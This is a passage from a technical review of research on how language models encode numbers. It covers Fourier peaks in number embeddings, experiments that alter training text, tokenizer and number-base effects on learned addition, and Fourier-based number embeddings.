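The probe for the remainder after division by 5 scores only 63.5%. The last digit determines this remainder, so converting the last-digit probe's answers would give a κ of about 84%. A linear probe for the remainder has to put numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 into one class, but these endings lie at opposite points on a circle of period 10. Only the waves of period 5 and 2.5 put them at the same point. The low score suggests that those two waves are noisier in this small model than the waves of period 10, 3.33 and 2. In the released models, the remainder is as easy to read as the last digit.

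### Four ways of changing the text

Fu and colleagues then trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the same data. The made-up sentence "The 12 boys sold 40 tickets" can serve as an example.

- **Fewer numbers in view.** The text stays the same, but attention works only within segments that contain at most k numbers. Each cut falls halfway through the text between two numbers. With k = 1, the segments here are "The 12 boys" and "sold 40 tickets", so nothing the model learns about 40 can come from 12. Position counts restart at each cut, and predictions across a cut don't count towards the training loss.
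- **Shorter context.** Each sequence of 1,024 tokens becomes a series of separate windows. In a window of two tokens, the model can use at most one earlier token.
- **Swapped numbers.** All words stay in place, and an unbroken run of numbers from other documents fills the number positions. If 7 and 8 follow each other elsewhere, the sentence might become "The 7 boys sold 8 tickets". Typical number sequences survive, but their connection to the words does not.
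- **Redrawn numbers.** An independent random draw replaces every number. The draws follow the overall frequencies in the corpus, so 10 is as common as before but can turn up anywhere.

| Training text | κ for the last digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% | 57.7% |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0% | 50.5% |
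| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | chance | about 10% |

The spectra, by contrast, hardly change. All of these models have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, including the one trained on redrawn numbers. The peaks and the separable remainders therefore need different explanations.

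### Uneven frequencies are enough for peaks

In the redrawn text, a model can learn nothing about a number except how common it is. This is enough to produce the peaks, because people use round numbers far more often than neighbouring ones.

Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words, for *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. They attribute much of this to rounding, since a speaker can describe an audience of 103 as "100" but not an audience of 100 as "103".

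The pattern appears in other languages too. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) measured how often the number words from 1 to 99 occur in books in six languages. The log frequencies of any two languages correlate at 0.97 or more, and numerals written in digits follow nearly the same profile. Apart from the general decline with size, log frequency rises by 1.13 for multiples of 10, by a further 0.40 for multiples of 5, by 0.13 for multiples of 3 and by 0.12 for even numbers. Divisibility by 7 has no effect.

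Woodin and colleagues found almost no effect for multiples of 5 once they had accounted for rounder numbers such as 50 and 250. However, their regression covers every number up to a million, most of which have six digits. Pajot and colleagues studied a range closer to the 1,000 numbers that have their own tokens.

One can estimate from these effects which peaks the number frequencies should produce. A bonus for multiples of 10 adds equally to all five harmonics of period 10. A bonus for multiples of 5 adds only to periods 5 and 2.5, and a bonus for even numbers only to period 2. With the values for English, log frequency has about 2.9 times as much power at periods 5 and 2.5 as at period 10, and about 2.3 times as much at period 2. Its power at period 3.33 is the same as at period 10. But Zhou and colleagues found a clear peak at period 10 and none at 3.33 in GPT-2-XL, which hints that number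 frequency isn't the only source of that model's peaks.

### How frequency gets into an embedding

With tied embeddings, the probability of the number n as the next token is proportional to exp(h · e(n)), where h is the final hidden state. Write p(n) for the share of n among all numbers in the corpus. In the redrawn text, the best possible prediction at any position where a number comes next is always p(n), whatever the surrounding words are. The model achieves this if

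h · e(n) = log p(n) + constant.

A single direction in the embeddings is enough to satisfy this equation. Each number's position along that direction is its log frequency, so the embeddings' spectrum has the same peaks as the spectrum of the log frequencies. Nothing in the training text brings 7, 17 and 27 closer together in any other direction. A probe therefore has little information beyond the raw counts, and it can't determine the last digit from those.

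Research on embeddings in general supports this account. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that output embeddings encode the logarithm of a token's average probability along a common direction, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares tied and separate input and output embeddings in OLMo-1B after 20 billion training tokens. The tied embeddings closely resemble the separate output embeddings, and in both, a vector's length depends on its token's frequency. The separate input embeddings are still close to their random initial values.

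That last result limits what the redrawing experiment can show. All of Fu and colleagues' language models have tied embeddings, so frequency can affect the embeddings through their use in scoring. In a model with a separate input table, frequency would have to affect that table some other way, and this experiment doesn't show that frequencies alone would produce peaks there.

It also does not show that peaks require uneven frequencies. The theorem on peaks and separability implies that if this kind of probe can read remainders from embeddings, those embeddings must have power at the harmonics. The baseline model's peaks could therefore come from at least two sources, the uneven frequencies of the numbers and the contexts in which they appear. One could separate the two by making all numbers equally common while leaving their contexts unchanged. If peaks still appeared, they would have to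 come from the contexts.

### Separable remainders need context

In ordinary text, a number's probability depends on its context, so no single direction can fit every context. If some context makes all the numbers ending in 1 more likely, h · e(n) has to rise for all of them. The simplest way to do this is for their embeddings to share a direction, which a linear probe can then use on numbers it has not seen.

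English ordinals illustrate how such contexts might work. The ending "st" follows 1, 21, 31 and 41, "nd" follows 2, 22 and 32, and "rd" follows 3, 23 and 33 (11, 12 and 13 are exceptions). To predict the ending, a model needs only the preceding token, but it has to treat 21 and 31 alike and 21 and 22 differently. Round numbers are more common in other contexts, such as after the word "about" or in the minutes of a time of day. One number can also help predict the next, in lists such as 5, 10, 15 or ranges such as 20–30.

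These examples are only illustrations, and Fu and colleagues didn't measure which phrases matter. Ordinals can't fully explain the periodic structure, because numbers ending in 4 through 9 all take "th".

The experiments show that both words and other numbers contribute. With one number per segment, the model can learn only from the words around each number, and κ is 45.0%. With swapped numbers, it can learn only from other numbers, and κ is 28.8%. Both are far below the 85.4% for the original text. Allowing eight numbers per segment recovers most of the difference.

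These results don't give the exact shares due to words and to other numbers, because the changes overlap. Cutting a text between numbers also shortens the context, which alone lowers κ, as the results with 64-token windows show. The one-number condition separates the two tokens of a longer number such as 2164, and swapping can put words between them. A useful control would cut the text at random places into segments of the same lengths.

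Fu and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects later learning. They fine-tuned the baseline and the model trained on redrawn numbers on additions with up to six and up to nine digits. The baseline learned both tasks much faster. But redrawing removes all the information a text carries about numbers, including their size, so separable remainders may explain only part of the baseline's advantage.

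### Word vectors that use only pairs

If co-occurrence is the source, even simple methods that count which words appear near each other should find some of the structure. Fu and colleagues tested two on the same 10 billion tokens. Word2vec learns vectors by pulling together words that occur close to each other. PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) starts from the quantity

log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j)),

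where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The value is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict, and the method replaces negative values with zero.

Both methods produced peaks and partly readable last digits, with κ of 29.3% for word2vec and 27.1% for PPMI. A Transformer limited to windows of two tokens did better, at 40.6%. This may be because word2vec normally treats the words before and after a number alike, whereas a language model learns what comes directly after it, including ordinal endings. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

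### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues kept the original text fixed and varied the network and the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. AdamW, the standard optimizer, adjusts each weight separately, while Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Mamba-2 is a recurrent network related to the Mamba models in the earlier survey.

| Network | κ for the last digit, Muon | κ for the last digit, AdamW |
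|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM, 12 layers | – | near 0 |

All these networks have peaks at the same periods. Except for the LSTM, the choice of network and optimizer changes κ by at most 16 points, far less than changing the text does.

Muon helps the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet but not Mamba-2. Its effect on the number embeddings must be indirect, because AdamW updates the embedding table even in the Muon runs. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. Muon spreads its updates more evenly over the directions of a weight matrix, which helps a Transformer learn rare items, and most three-digit numbers are rare. Nobody has tested this for number embeddings, and it doesn't explain why Mamba-2 scores slightly higher with AdamW. That gap is only 3.4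 points, so it may disappear if the training runs are repeated.

The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number counts, so it seems to have failed because it learned little about numbers beyond their frequency. Reducing the model from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Fu and colleagues then added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer. The condition number of the within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048, and κ rose from chance to 85% for even/odd and 39% for the last digit.

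Recurrence itself is therefore not the obstacle. One plausible explanation is that, without residual connections, the gradient for the input embeddings has to pass back through every layer and may weaken on the way, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Even with a condition number of 1,048, the two bounds on the Fisher ratio for the last digit differ by a factor of more than 9,000, so the drop in condition number alone could not have predicted how well the probe would do.

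### Gradual growth during training

For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, the power at the harmonics and the accuracy of the probes both rise smoothly during the baseline's training. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic often show a sudden jump instead, memorising the examples first and beginning to solve new ones much later. Fu and colleagues attribute the smooth rise to the training text, which continually provides new contexts rather than a fixed set of problems to memorise.

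This fits the co-occurrence account, since evidence from many weak contexts should build up slowly. It is weaker evidence about the peaks, because Fu and colleagues tracked total harmonic power, which also grows when all embeddings become longer. Peak height relative to neighbouring frequencies would be a better measure of whether frequency produces peaks first and context makes the remainders separable later.

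### A theory based on symmetry

These experiments show that co-occurrence matters, but not why it should produce waves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive waves mathematically for months, years and places. Their starting point is that word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products match a table M of co-occurrences:

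M_ij = (P_ij − P_i · P_j) / (½ · (P_ij + P_i · P_j)).

This is close to the logarithm that PPMI uses. The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M, the patterns that multiplication by M only rescales. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one component of the word vectors.

Now suppose that how strongly two months attract each other depends only on the time between them. March and May then have the same entry in M as October and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. If C(m) is the entry for months m apart, multiplying M by a wave of frequency ν gives

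Σ C(a − b) · exp(2πiνb) = exp(2πiνa) · Σ C(m) · exp(−2πiνm),

where the first sum runs over all months b and the second over all distances m around the year. The wave comes out unchanged except for a factor, so it is an eigenvector. The factor is its eigenvalue, λ(ν), and equals the Fourier transform of C. The month vectors therefore consist of sines and cosines, with power λ(ν) at each frequency.

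In Wikipedia, the entries of C fall off roughly exponentially with distance, so slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. For months, the sine and cosine that complete one cycle a year have the largest eigenvalues, and they place the months on a circle. Years form a line rather than a cycle, so their main components trace an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B.

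The circle does not depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues reset every month–month entry of M to the value for unrelated words, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, and this provides enough information to restore the circle. This resembles the one-number condition of Fu and colleagues, where words alone still make the last digit partly readable.

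### How far the symmetry theory covers numbers

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as a case like historical years, but they don't test number lines. Their solution for years also doesn't predict peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because with an exponential C, power declines steadily as the period gets shorter.

The general derivation does allow such peaks if C itself repeats. For example, if 1,000 numbers lie on a ring and C(m) falls off as exp(−m/100), the eigenvalue at period 10 is about 0.05. Adding 0.01 to C whenever the distance is a multiple of 10 makes numbers with the same last digit appear together about 1% more often than they otherwise would. Because 100 numbers share each last digit, this adds 0.01 · 100 = 1 to the eigenvalue at every harmonic of period 10 and nothing at other frequencies. The peak at period 10 is then about 20 times as high as its surroundings.

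It is not known whether real text has a C of this kind, and there is reason to doubt that numbers obey the symmetry well. The symmetry requires C to depend only on distance, so C would have to be the same for 20 and 30 as for 23 and 33. Round numbers probably violate this, since people use them together as estimates. Karkada and colleagues saw a milder violation in the years of the two world wars, which are the subject of unusually many articles and put kinks in the curve.

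The theory also leaves out the frequency explanation of peaks, because M divides each co-occurrence by the frequencies of the two words, so it concerns only the structure that comes from context. It describes methods that use pairs of words, and in Fu and colleagues' comparison these methods made the last digit much less readable than a Transformer did.

In Gemma 2 2B, years that share a last digit, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar hidden states, but this isn't direct support. Karkada and colleagues attribute the similarity to the tokenizer, which gives each digit its own token, so both years end in the token 5.

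### Does resistance to noise explain digit codes?

Levy and Geva offered a different explanation, conjecturing that models store digits because digits resist noise. They assumed that base 10 in particular comes from the training data, because a number's digits are often useful to a model.

Fu and colleagues' results count against noise resistance as the origin of the structure in embeddings. A model limited to two-token windows can hardly calculate anything, since it never sees two numbers and a result together, yet its κ reaches 40.6%. PPMI has no layers in which noise could build up, and its vectors still reach 27.1%. The model trained on redrawn numbers has the same layers and numerical precision as the baseline, but its remainders are at chance. Levy and Geva could reply that random numbers leave nothing worth protecting from noise, but that would make useful contexts the deciding factor.

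Noise resistance also can't explain why the base is 10, because digits in base 7 or base 12 would be about as robust. The second half of the conjecture, that the training data makes decimal digits useful, is much more plausible. The ordinal endings show how the data could do this without containing any arithmetic.

The conjecture may still explain part of the rise from 40.6% to 85.4%, or why a model keeps digits in its hidden states once the embeddings supply them. Levy and Geva based it on hidden states, which these experiments didn't probe. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same text with different amounts of random noise added to its hidden states. If models learn digit codes because the codes resist noise, more noise should make the digits easier to read, at least until there is too much noise for the model to learn.

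## Training on arithmetic alone: when the periodic structure fails to appear

In the first experiments, models trained only on addition problems developed periodic embeddings less readily than language models did, even though last digits matter in addition. Addition problems lack the many contexts in ordinary text where numbers with the same last digit behave alike. In later experiments, the outcome depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers.

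### GPT-2 without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on 27,400 additions of two numbers up to 260, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. The random start got 500 passes through the data and the pretrained start only 50. They then tested both on 3,420 other problems:

| | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.74% | 94.44% |
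| Wrong answers | about 9 | about 190 |
| Peaks at short periods in the embeddings | yes | no |
| Peaks at short periods in the layers' outputs | yes | no |

All of the from-scratch model's answers were within 2 of the correct one, and many were off by exactly one. The pretrained model approaches the sum over many layers, while in the from-scratch model a single MLP, in layer 40, determines the answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the from-scratch model only approximates the sum, without computing its last digit separately.

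The periodic structure may fail to appear because a number shares more possible sums with its neighbours than with other numbers that end in the same digit. Adding 7 to each number from 0 to 260 gives the sums 7 to 267, and adding 8 gives 8 to 268, so 7 and 8 share 260 of their 261 possible sums. The numbers 7 and 17 share only 251.

In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) show that embeddings can follow these statistics closely. They trained a small feed-forward network on plain addition with one token per number, starting from unusually small random weights. Early in training, the number embeddings formed an ordered line that matched the overlap between the numbers' answers. Later, the even numbers separated from the odd ones. Yao and colleagues attribute this second stage to joint statistics of the answer and the other number in the sum, which affect the embeddings only weakly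 while the weights are small.

An odd–even split is a wave of period 2, so embeddings trained on single-token addition can have a short period. However, the network is much smaller than GPT-2-XL, and the split accounts for only one of the periods 2, 5 and 10.

### What the embedding transplant isolates

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether pretrained embeddings alone could make up for the missing pretraining. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% accuracy when they trained it from scratch. When they used frozen pretrained token embeddings and trained the other layers from random weights, accuracy rose to 100%. The model also learned much faster, and the result held for all five random seeds.

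This is strong evidence that the pretrained embeddings contain something useful for addition and the other layers can learn to use it from addition problems alone. It doesn't show which part is useful, because besides the periodic components, the pretrained vectors encode the numbers' sizes, their tens and hundreds digits and how common they are. Freezing the embeddings is a second change, because it stops the model from memorising training problems by adjusting them. GPT-2 normally uses the same table to score possible answers, so the transplant probably replaced and froze the output weights too.

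None of the studies covered here removed only the periodic components and then repeated the transplant. Zhou and colleagues applied frequency filters to the outputs of attention and the MLPs in GPT-2-XL, and Kadlčík and colleagues moved four embeddings towards the sinusoidal pattern instead of removing it.

The missing experiment would be simple. For the numbers 0 to 519, one could replace each embedding e(n) with

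e(n) − μ_r + μ,

where μ_r is the mean embedding of all numbers with the same last digit and μ is the overall mean. This gives every last digit the same mean, so the power at all harmonics of period 10 becomes exactly zero, while differences among numbers that share a last digit stay as they were. If the transplant still produced 100% accuracy, those harmonics would not be the reason it works. Frozen random vectors would test the effect of freezing, and pretrained vectors assigned to the wrong numbers would test whether their arrangement matters.

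Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, come closest to testing what a particular kind of embedding contributes. Their task was addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, and a feed-forward network saw a quarter of all pairs. They compared four ways of representing the numbers:

| Representation | What it contains | How the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | a separate direction for each number | memorised first, solved new problems much later |
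| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | general information from text | memorised first, solved new problems much later |
| Binary digits | the number in base 2 | improved steadily on new problems |
| Sines and cosines that fit the modulus | waves that repeat every 113 numbers | learned training and new problems together |

Waves that match the task therefore help a great deal, even without pretraining on text. The vectors from a pretrained text model didn't remove the delay. This may be because periods of 2, 5 and 10 are a poor match for arithmetic modulo 113, but that is only a guess, since Xu and colleagues don't report a spectrum for these vectors.

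Embeddings transplanted from a small network that had only partly learned a task let a larger network learn the same task without the usual delay. An embedding transplant can therefore succeed without any text, so the gain in GPT-2-small shows that text pretraining is a good source of number embeddings but doesn't show that it is the only one.

### Single-token and multi-token addition

Fu and colleagues narrowed the original claim by training their 300-million-parameter Transformer from scratch on two kinds of addition. In the first, each number had one to nine digits and could take up to three tokens. In the second, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. Every run used 3 billion training tokens, and they tested each optimizer, Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds.

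| | Up to 9 digits | Up to 3 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each number to be added | one to three | one |
| Training problems | sampled from a vast number of pairs | about 500,000 pairs, each seen about 1,000 times |
| Spectrum | same peaks with both optimizers | varies with optimizer and seed |
| κ for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 | near 100% | near chance |
| Accuracy of a circular probe for the last digit | 84% | 11% |

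Models trained only on arithmetic can learn periods 2, 5 and 10, but they don't do so reliably when every number and sum is a single token, as in the original GPT-2 experiments.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the splitting of numbers into tokens, which turns every output token into a sum that wraps around at 1,000. Take 123,456,789 + 456,789,321 = 580,246,110. With three digits per token, the model has to produce three output tokens:

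| Group | Sum of the two tokens | Carry from the right | Total | Output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 789 + 321 | 0 | 1,110 | 110 |
| Middle | 456 + 789 | 1 | 1,246 | 246 |
| First | 123 + 456 | 1 | 580 | 580 |

Each output token is the total modulo 1,000. In symbols,

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000,

where a_i and b_i are the tokens in group i, c_i is the output token and γ_i is a carry of 0 or 1. The last group always has γ = 0.

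In single-token addition, by contrast, sums never wrap around. No sum exceeds 999, so the training problems would be the same if sums wrapped at 1,000, at 1,111 or not at all.

The wrap also removes the advantage of representing numbers on a line. If the last group of the second number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, then so is the last group of the answer, whatever the first number is. The tokens 7 and 8 no longer lead to more similar answers than 7 and 17 do. Knowing the size of the numbers still helps predict the first group of the answer, so a model that adds long numbers needs both size and periodic information.

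### How much depends on the random seed

The single-token runs failed in different ways. With AdamW, one seed fitted the training problems and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly began to solve new ones. The other seed never fully fitted the training problems. Muon produced spectral peaks, but at frequencies unrelated to periods 2, 5 and 10.

κ stayed near chance in all of these runs, so one model learned to solve new additions without linearly separable remainders in its embeddings. Similarly, the GPT-2-XL trained from scratch reached 94.44% accuracy without short-period components. With only two seeds per optimizer, it is hard to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

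The two tasks differ in their training data as well as in the number of tokens. The single-token model saw the same half a million pairs repeatedly, which encourages memorising, while the other model saw a much wider range of problems. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a more closely matched comparison on six-digit addition, using one tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits and another that gave most numbers of up to six digits their own token. Only the three-digit tokenizer led to Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 and to readable remainders for division by those numbers.

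This comparison has a different weakness. A tokenizer that covers six-digit numbers needs up to a million number tokens, so the model sees each one far less often than a three-digit token and has less chance to learn a good embedding for it. But rare tokens can't explain the failure on three-digit addition, and a small set of repeated problems is a much less likely explanation for the failure on six-digit addition. Together, the two results make a good case that splitting numbers is what matters.

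### Modular addition in small networks

Research on addition modulo a fixed number had already shown that wrapping can affect what a network learns. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early but began to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

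The trained embeddings had noticeable power at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network relied on five of them: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. At each frequency, the embedding places a number on a circle. The layers then add the angles of the two inputs with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb),

and its counterpart for the sine, where w is 2π times the frequency. Finally, each possible answer c gets a score made up of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)), which are all largest when c is the correct answer.

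Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37. At frequency 14/113, the number 100 lies 0.389 of a turn around the circle and 50 lies at 0.195. The angles add up to 0.584, which is the position of 37. The network needs no separate step for sums that reach or exceed 113, because whole turns don't change a position on the circle.

One circle isn't precise enough to single out the correct answer. At frequency 14/113, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. But at 35/113, 45 scores −0.99, so summing over several frequencies separates the two clearly.

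Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from its output scores greatly increased the loss. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that what they had removed was mostly left over from memorising.

Waves are a convenient way for a network to add modulo a number, but the task doesn't require them. In principle, it could instead add positions on a line and subtract 113 whenever the total reaches 113. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks learned a general solution only with some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. They suggest that weight decay favours waves because waves need smaller weights than memorising does.

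In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later trained MLPs and Transformers with one to four layers on modular addition with many different moduli. Individual neurons followed waves of a single frequency, and in networks with learned embeddings, the number of different frequencies grew only logarithmically with the modulus.

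Modular multiplication also leads to waves, but not in numerical order. For example, every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, and the powers run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that Transformers learn waves along such a list for ten prime moduli from 59 to 113. With modulus 113, about 80% of random seeds gave this result. A flat spectrum in numerical order therefore doesn't rule out periodic structure in another order, although numerical order is the natural one to test for addition.

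### Why periods 2, 5 and 10?

A sum modulo 1,000 helps explain why a model would learn waves, but not why it would learn these particular ones. The method Nanda and colleagues describe works with many frequencies k/1000. A spectrum of 1,000 numbers distinguishes 500 frequencies, and only five of them are harmonics of period 10. A network that picked six of the 500 at random would include at least one of those five only about 6% of the time.

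Fu and colleagues argue that with tied embeddings, where input and output share one table, sums modulo 1,000 push the embeddings towards high total power at the harmonics of period 1,000, and therefore at the harmonics of every divisor of 1,000. The second step doesn't follow. With 1,000 numbers, every frequency above 0 is a harmonic of period 1,000, so the total only measures how much the embeddings differ from one another. All of it could lie at frequencies such as 7/1000 or 123/1000, which aren't harmonics of any smaller divisor. Tied embeddings also aren't necessary for waves, which appeared in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied even though it had separate tables for input and output.

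The tokenizer may be part of the explanation. Llama 3's tokenizer, which Fu and colleagues use by default, groups digits from the left, so the formula with modulo 1,000 in every group holds only when the groups line up. For 2164 + 1357 = 3521, the tokens are 216 and 4, 135 and 7, and 352 and 1. The last output token is 4 + 7 modulo 10. For 2164 + 35 = 2199, the last output token is 9, which the model has to get by combining the token 4 with the last digit of the token 35.

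If the addition experiments used this grouping, some problems wrap at 10, some at 100 and some at 1,000. Waves of period 10, 5 and 2 complete a whole number of cycles over all three ranges, while a wave of frequency 7/1000 does so only over 1,000. Training the same model with digits grouped from the right would show whether the grouping matters.

Writing one digit per token would make every output a sum modulo 10, but ten digit tokens are too few for a convincing spectrum. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) fits waves to the ten digit embeddings of a two-layer model trained from scratch on multiplication. The fit uses a constant and the waves of period 10, 5 and 2. On average, these would explain 56% of the variation in ten random vectors. Adding the two remaining frequencies gives a perfect fit for any ten vectors.

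### Other number bases

To see whether the periods come from base 10, Fu and colleagues trained models on additions of up to six digits in three bases:

| Base | Prime factors | Remainders that a probe reads perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 · 5 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 · 5 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | 2 · 2 · 2 · 2 | none, with peaks at arbitrary frequencies |

The base 15 result is clear evidence that the periods depend on the numeral system. Nothing about the network or the optimizer specifically favours periods of 2, 5 and 10.

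For base 16, Fu and colleagues appeal to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which states that if two numbers have no common factor greater than 1, a number's remainders after division by each of them determine its remainder after division by their product. For example, a last digit that is odd and leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 must be 7. Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into two smaller, independent tasks, addition modulo 2 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split, because 16 isn't a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model has too little incentive to learn even the remainder modulo 2.

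Yet parity works the same way in base 16 as in base 10. The sum of two odd numbers is even in any base, and in both of these bases the last digit alone determines whether a number is even. Knowing the parity of the answer rules out half of the possible output tokens in either one.

The theorem also doesn't quite match the base 10 result. If tokens hold three digits, numbers wrap around at 1,000, which splits into 8 and 125, not into 2 and 5. Remainders modulo 2 and 5 are useful because 2 and 5 divide 1,000, and by the same reasoning, remainders modulo 2, 4, 8 and 16 should be useful in base 16.

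Experiments on other tasks make it harder still to blame the missing factors:

- McCracken and colleagues included moduli that are powers of two, such as 64 and 256, and found that the modulus had little effect on what the networks learned. They still used waves.
- *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) trained Transformers from scratch to find the largest number that divides two others. With numbers written in base 2, the models learned to recognise the common divisors 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Those models read one digit at a time, so they could use the zeros at the end of a number.
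- *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) used a task built on the Collatz sequence, in which one halves even numbers and triples odd ones before adding 1. Models learned to sort numbers by their remainders modulo powers of 2. They did so even in odd bases, where the last digit doesn't reveal parity, although the task was easier in bases divisible by a large power of 2.

A power-of-two base therefore doesn't prevent a Transformer from learning parity. The results of McCracken and colleagues suggest another explanation for the base 16 model's behavior. A network can add modulo 4,096 (16³) using waves at a few arbitrary frequencies, none of which has to be a harmonic of period 16. Such a network would have peaks at unexpected frequencies and fail the probes, as this one does. Under this explanation, the base 16 result is what one would expect from wrapping alone, and the results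 for bases 10 and 15 need an extra explanation.

The theorem may still describe a real tendency. In base 10, periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. In base 16, parity leaves eight possible last digits, and there is no second, independent remainder to distinguish them. But this would explain only why training doesn't favor period 2, not why there is no peak at period 16.

Fu and colleagues describe the base 16 model's spectrum and probe scores but not its accuracy, which matters because the model may not have learned to add at all. Testing more bases would check their explanation directly. If it is right, base 9 should fail like base 16, because 9 is 3 · 3, and base 12 should produce remainders modulo 3 and 4.

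### Does pretraining on text give a head start?

Training on multi-token addition alone can produce separable remainders, but a model may learn addition faster if it has already acquired them from text. The fine-tuning comparison by Fu and colleagues fits this idea, since their baseline model learned six-digit and nine-digit addition much faster than the model trained on redrawn numbers.

The two models differ in more than their embeddings. In the normal text, a number helps predict what follows, so training favored attention modules and MLPs that pass information about numbers along. In the redrawn text, a number's identity doesn't help predict anything else, so the best strategy is to ignore it. The model trained on redrawn text may therefore start fine-tuning with layers that have learned to discard information that addition requires.

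The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the embeddings less well than the GPT-2 transplant, in which every layer above the embeddings started from random weights. Swapping the two pretrained models' embedding tables before fine-tuning would combine the two designs. The embeddings would be responsible for the advantage if it moved with the table, but if it stayed with the other layers, separable remainders in the embeddings would matter less than the learning curves suggest.

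## Number embeddings built from sines and cosines

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that an otherwise untrained GPT-2 could learn addition perfectly when given frozen pretrained embeddings. Largely the same team then designed number embeddings by hand instead of taking them from a pretrained model. Their method, Fourier Number Embedding (*FoNE*; Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026), gives each number a single token and a fixed vector of sines and cosines. By their count, 12345.6789 takes five tokens in Llama 3.2 and ten in Llama 2, but one in FoNE.

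### From a number to a vector

For each period T, FoNE places a number x on a circle:

φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)).

The periods are powers of 10. Whole numbers with up to m digits need the periods 10, 100 and so on up to 10^m. Each decimal place adds a shorter period, first 1 and then 0.1. Every digit therefore takes two dimensions. The codes for 18 and 4.17 work out as follows:

| Number | Period | Remainder | Angle | Cosine, sine |
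|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 8 | 288° | 0.309, −0.951 |
| 18 | 100 | 18 | 64.8° | 0.426, 0.905 |
| 4.17 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 252° | −0.309, −0.951 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 0.17 | 61.2° | 0.482, 0.876 |
| 4.17 | 10 | 4.17 | 150.1° | −0.867, 0.498 |

The code for 18 is (0.309, −0.951, 0.426, 0.905). A model uses the same periods for every number, so one that handles two decimal places would also give 18 the pair (1, 0) for each decimal place.

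In principle, the longest period alone is enough to identify 4.17, since the angle of 150.1° determines the number. But like Levy and Geva's base-2,000 circle, this circle makes nearby numbers hard to distinguish. 4.17 and 4.18 are only 0.36° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle of period 0.1.

Before the text reaches the model, a parser finds each number and replaces it with the token [NUM]. The model looks up the learned embedding of [NUM] and adds the number's code to it. The code is much shorter than the embedding, so it is first padded with zeros or expanded by a learned linear layer. Both options gave nearly the same accuracy.

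### From a hidden state to digits

To write a number, the model first predicts [NUM] as the next token. A decoder then reads the number from the last hidden state, using two entries for each digit. It compares each pair with ten fixed points, φ(0, 10) to φ(9, 10), and picks the digit whose point has the largest dot product with the pair. The ten points are the digit positions in Levy and Geva's circular probe, and are the same for units, tens and hundreds. Training treats each digit as a separate ten-way classification and averages the loss over all digits.

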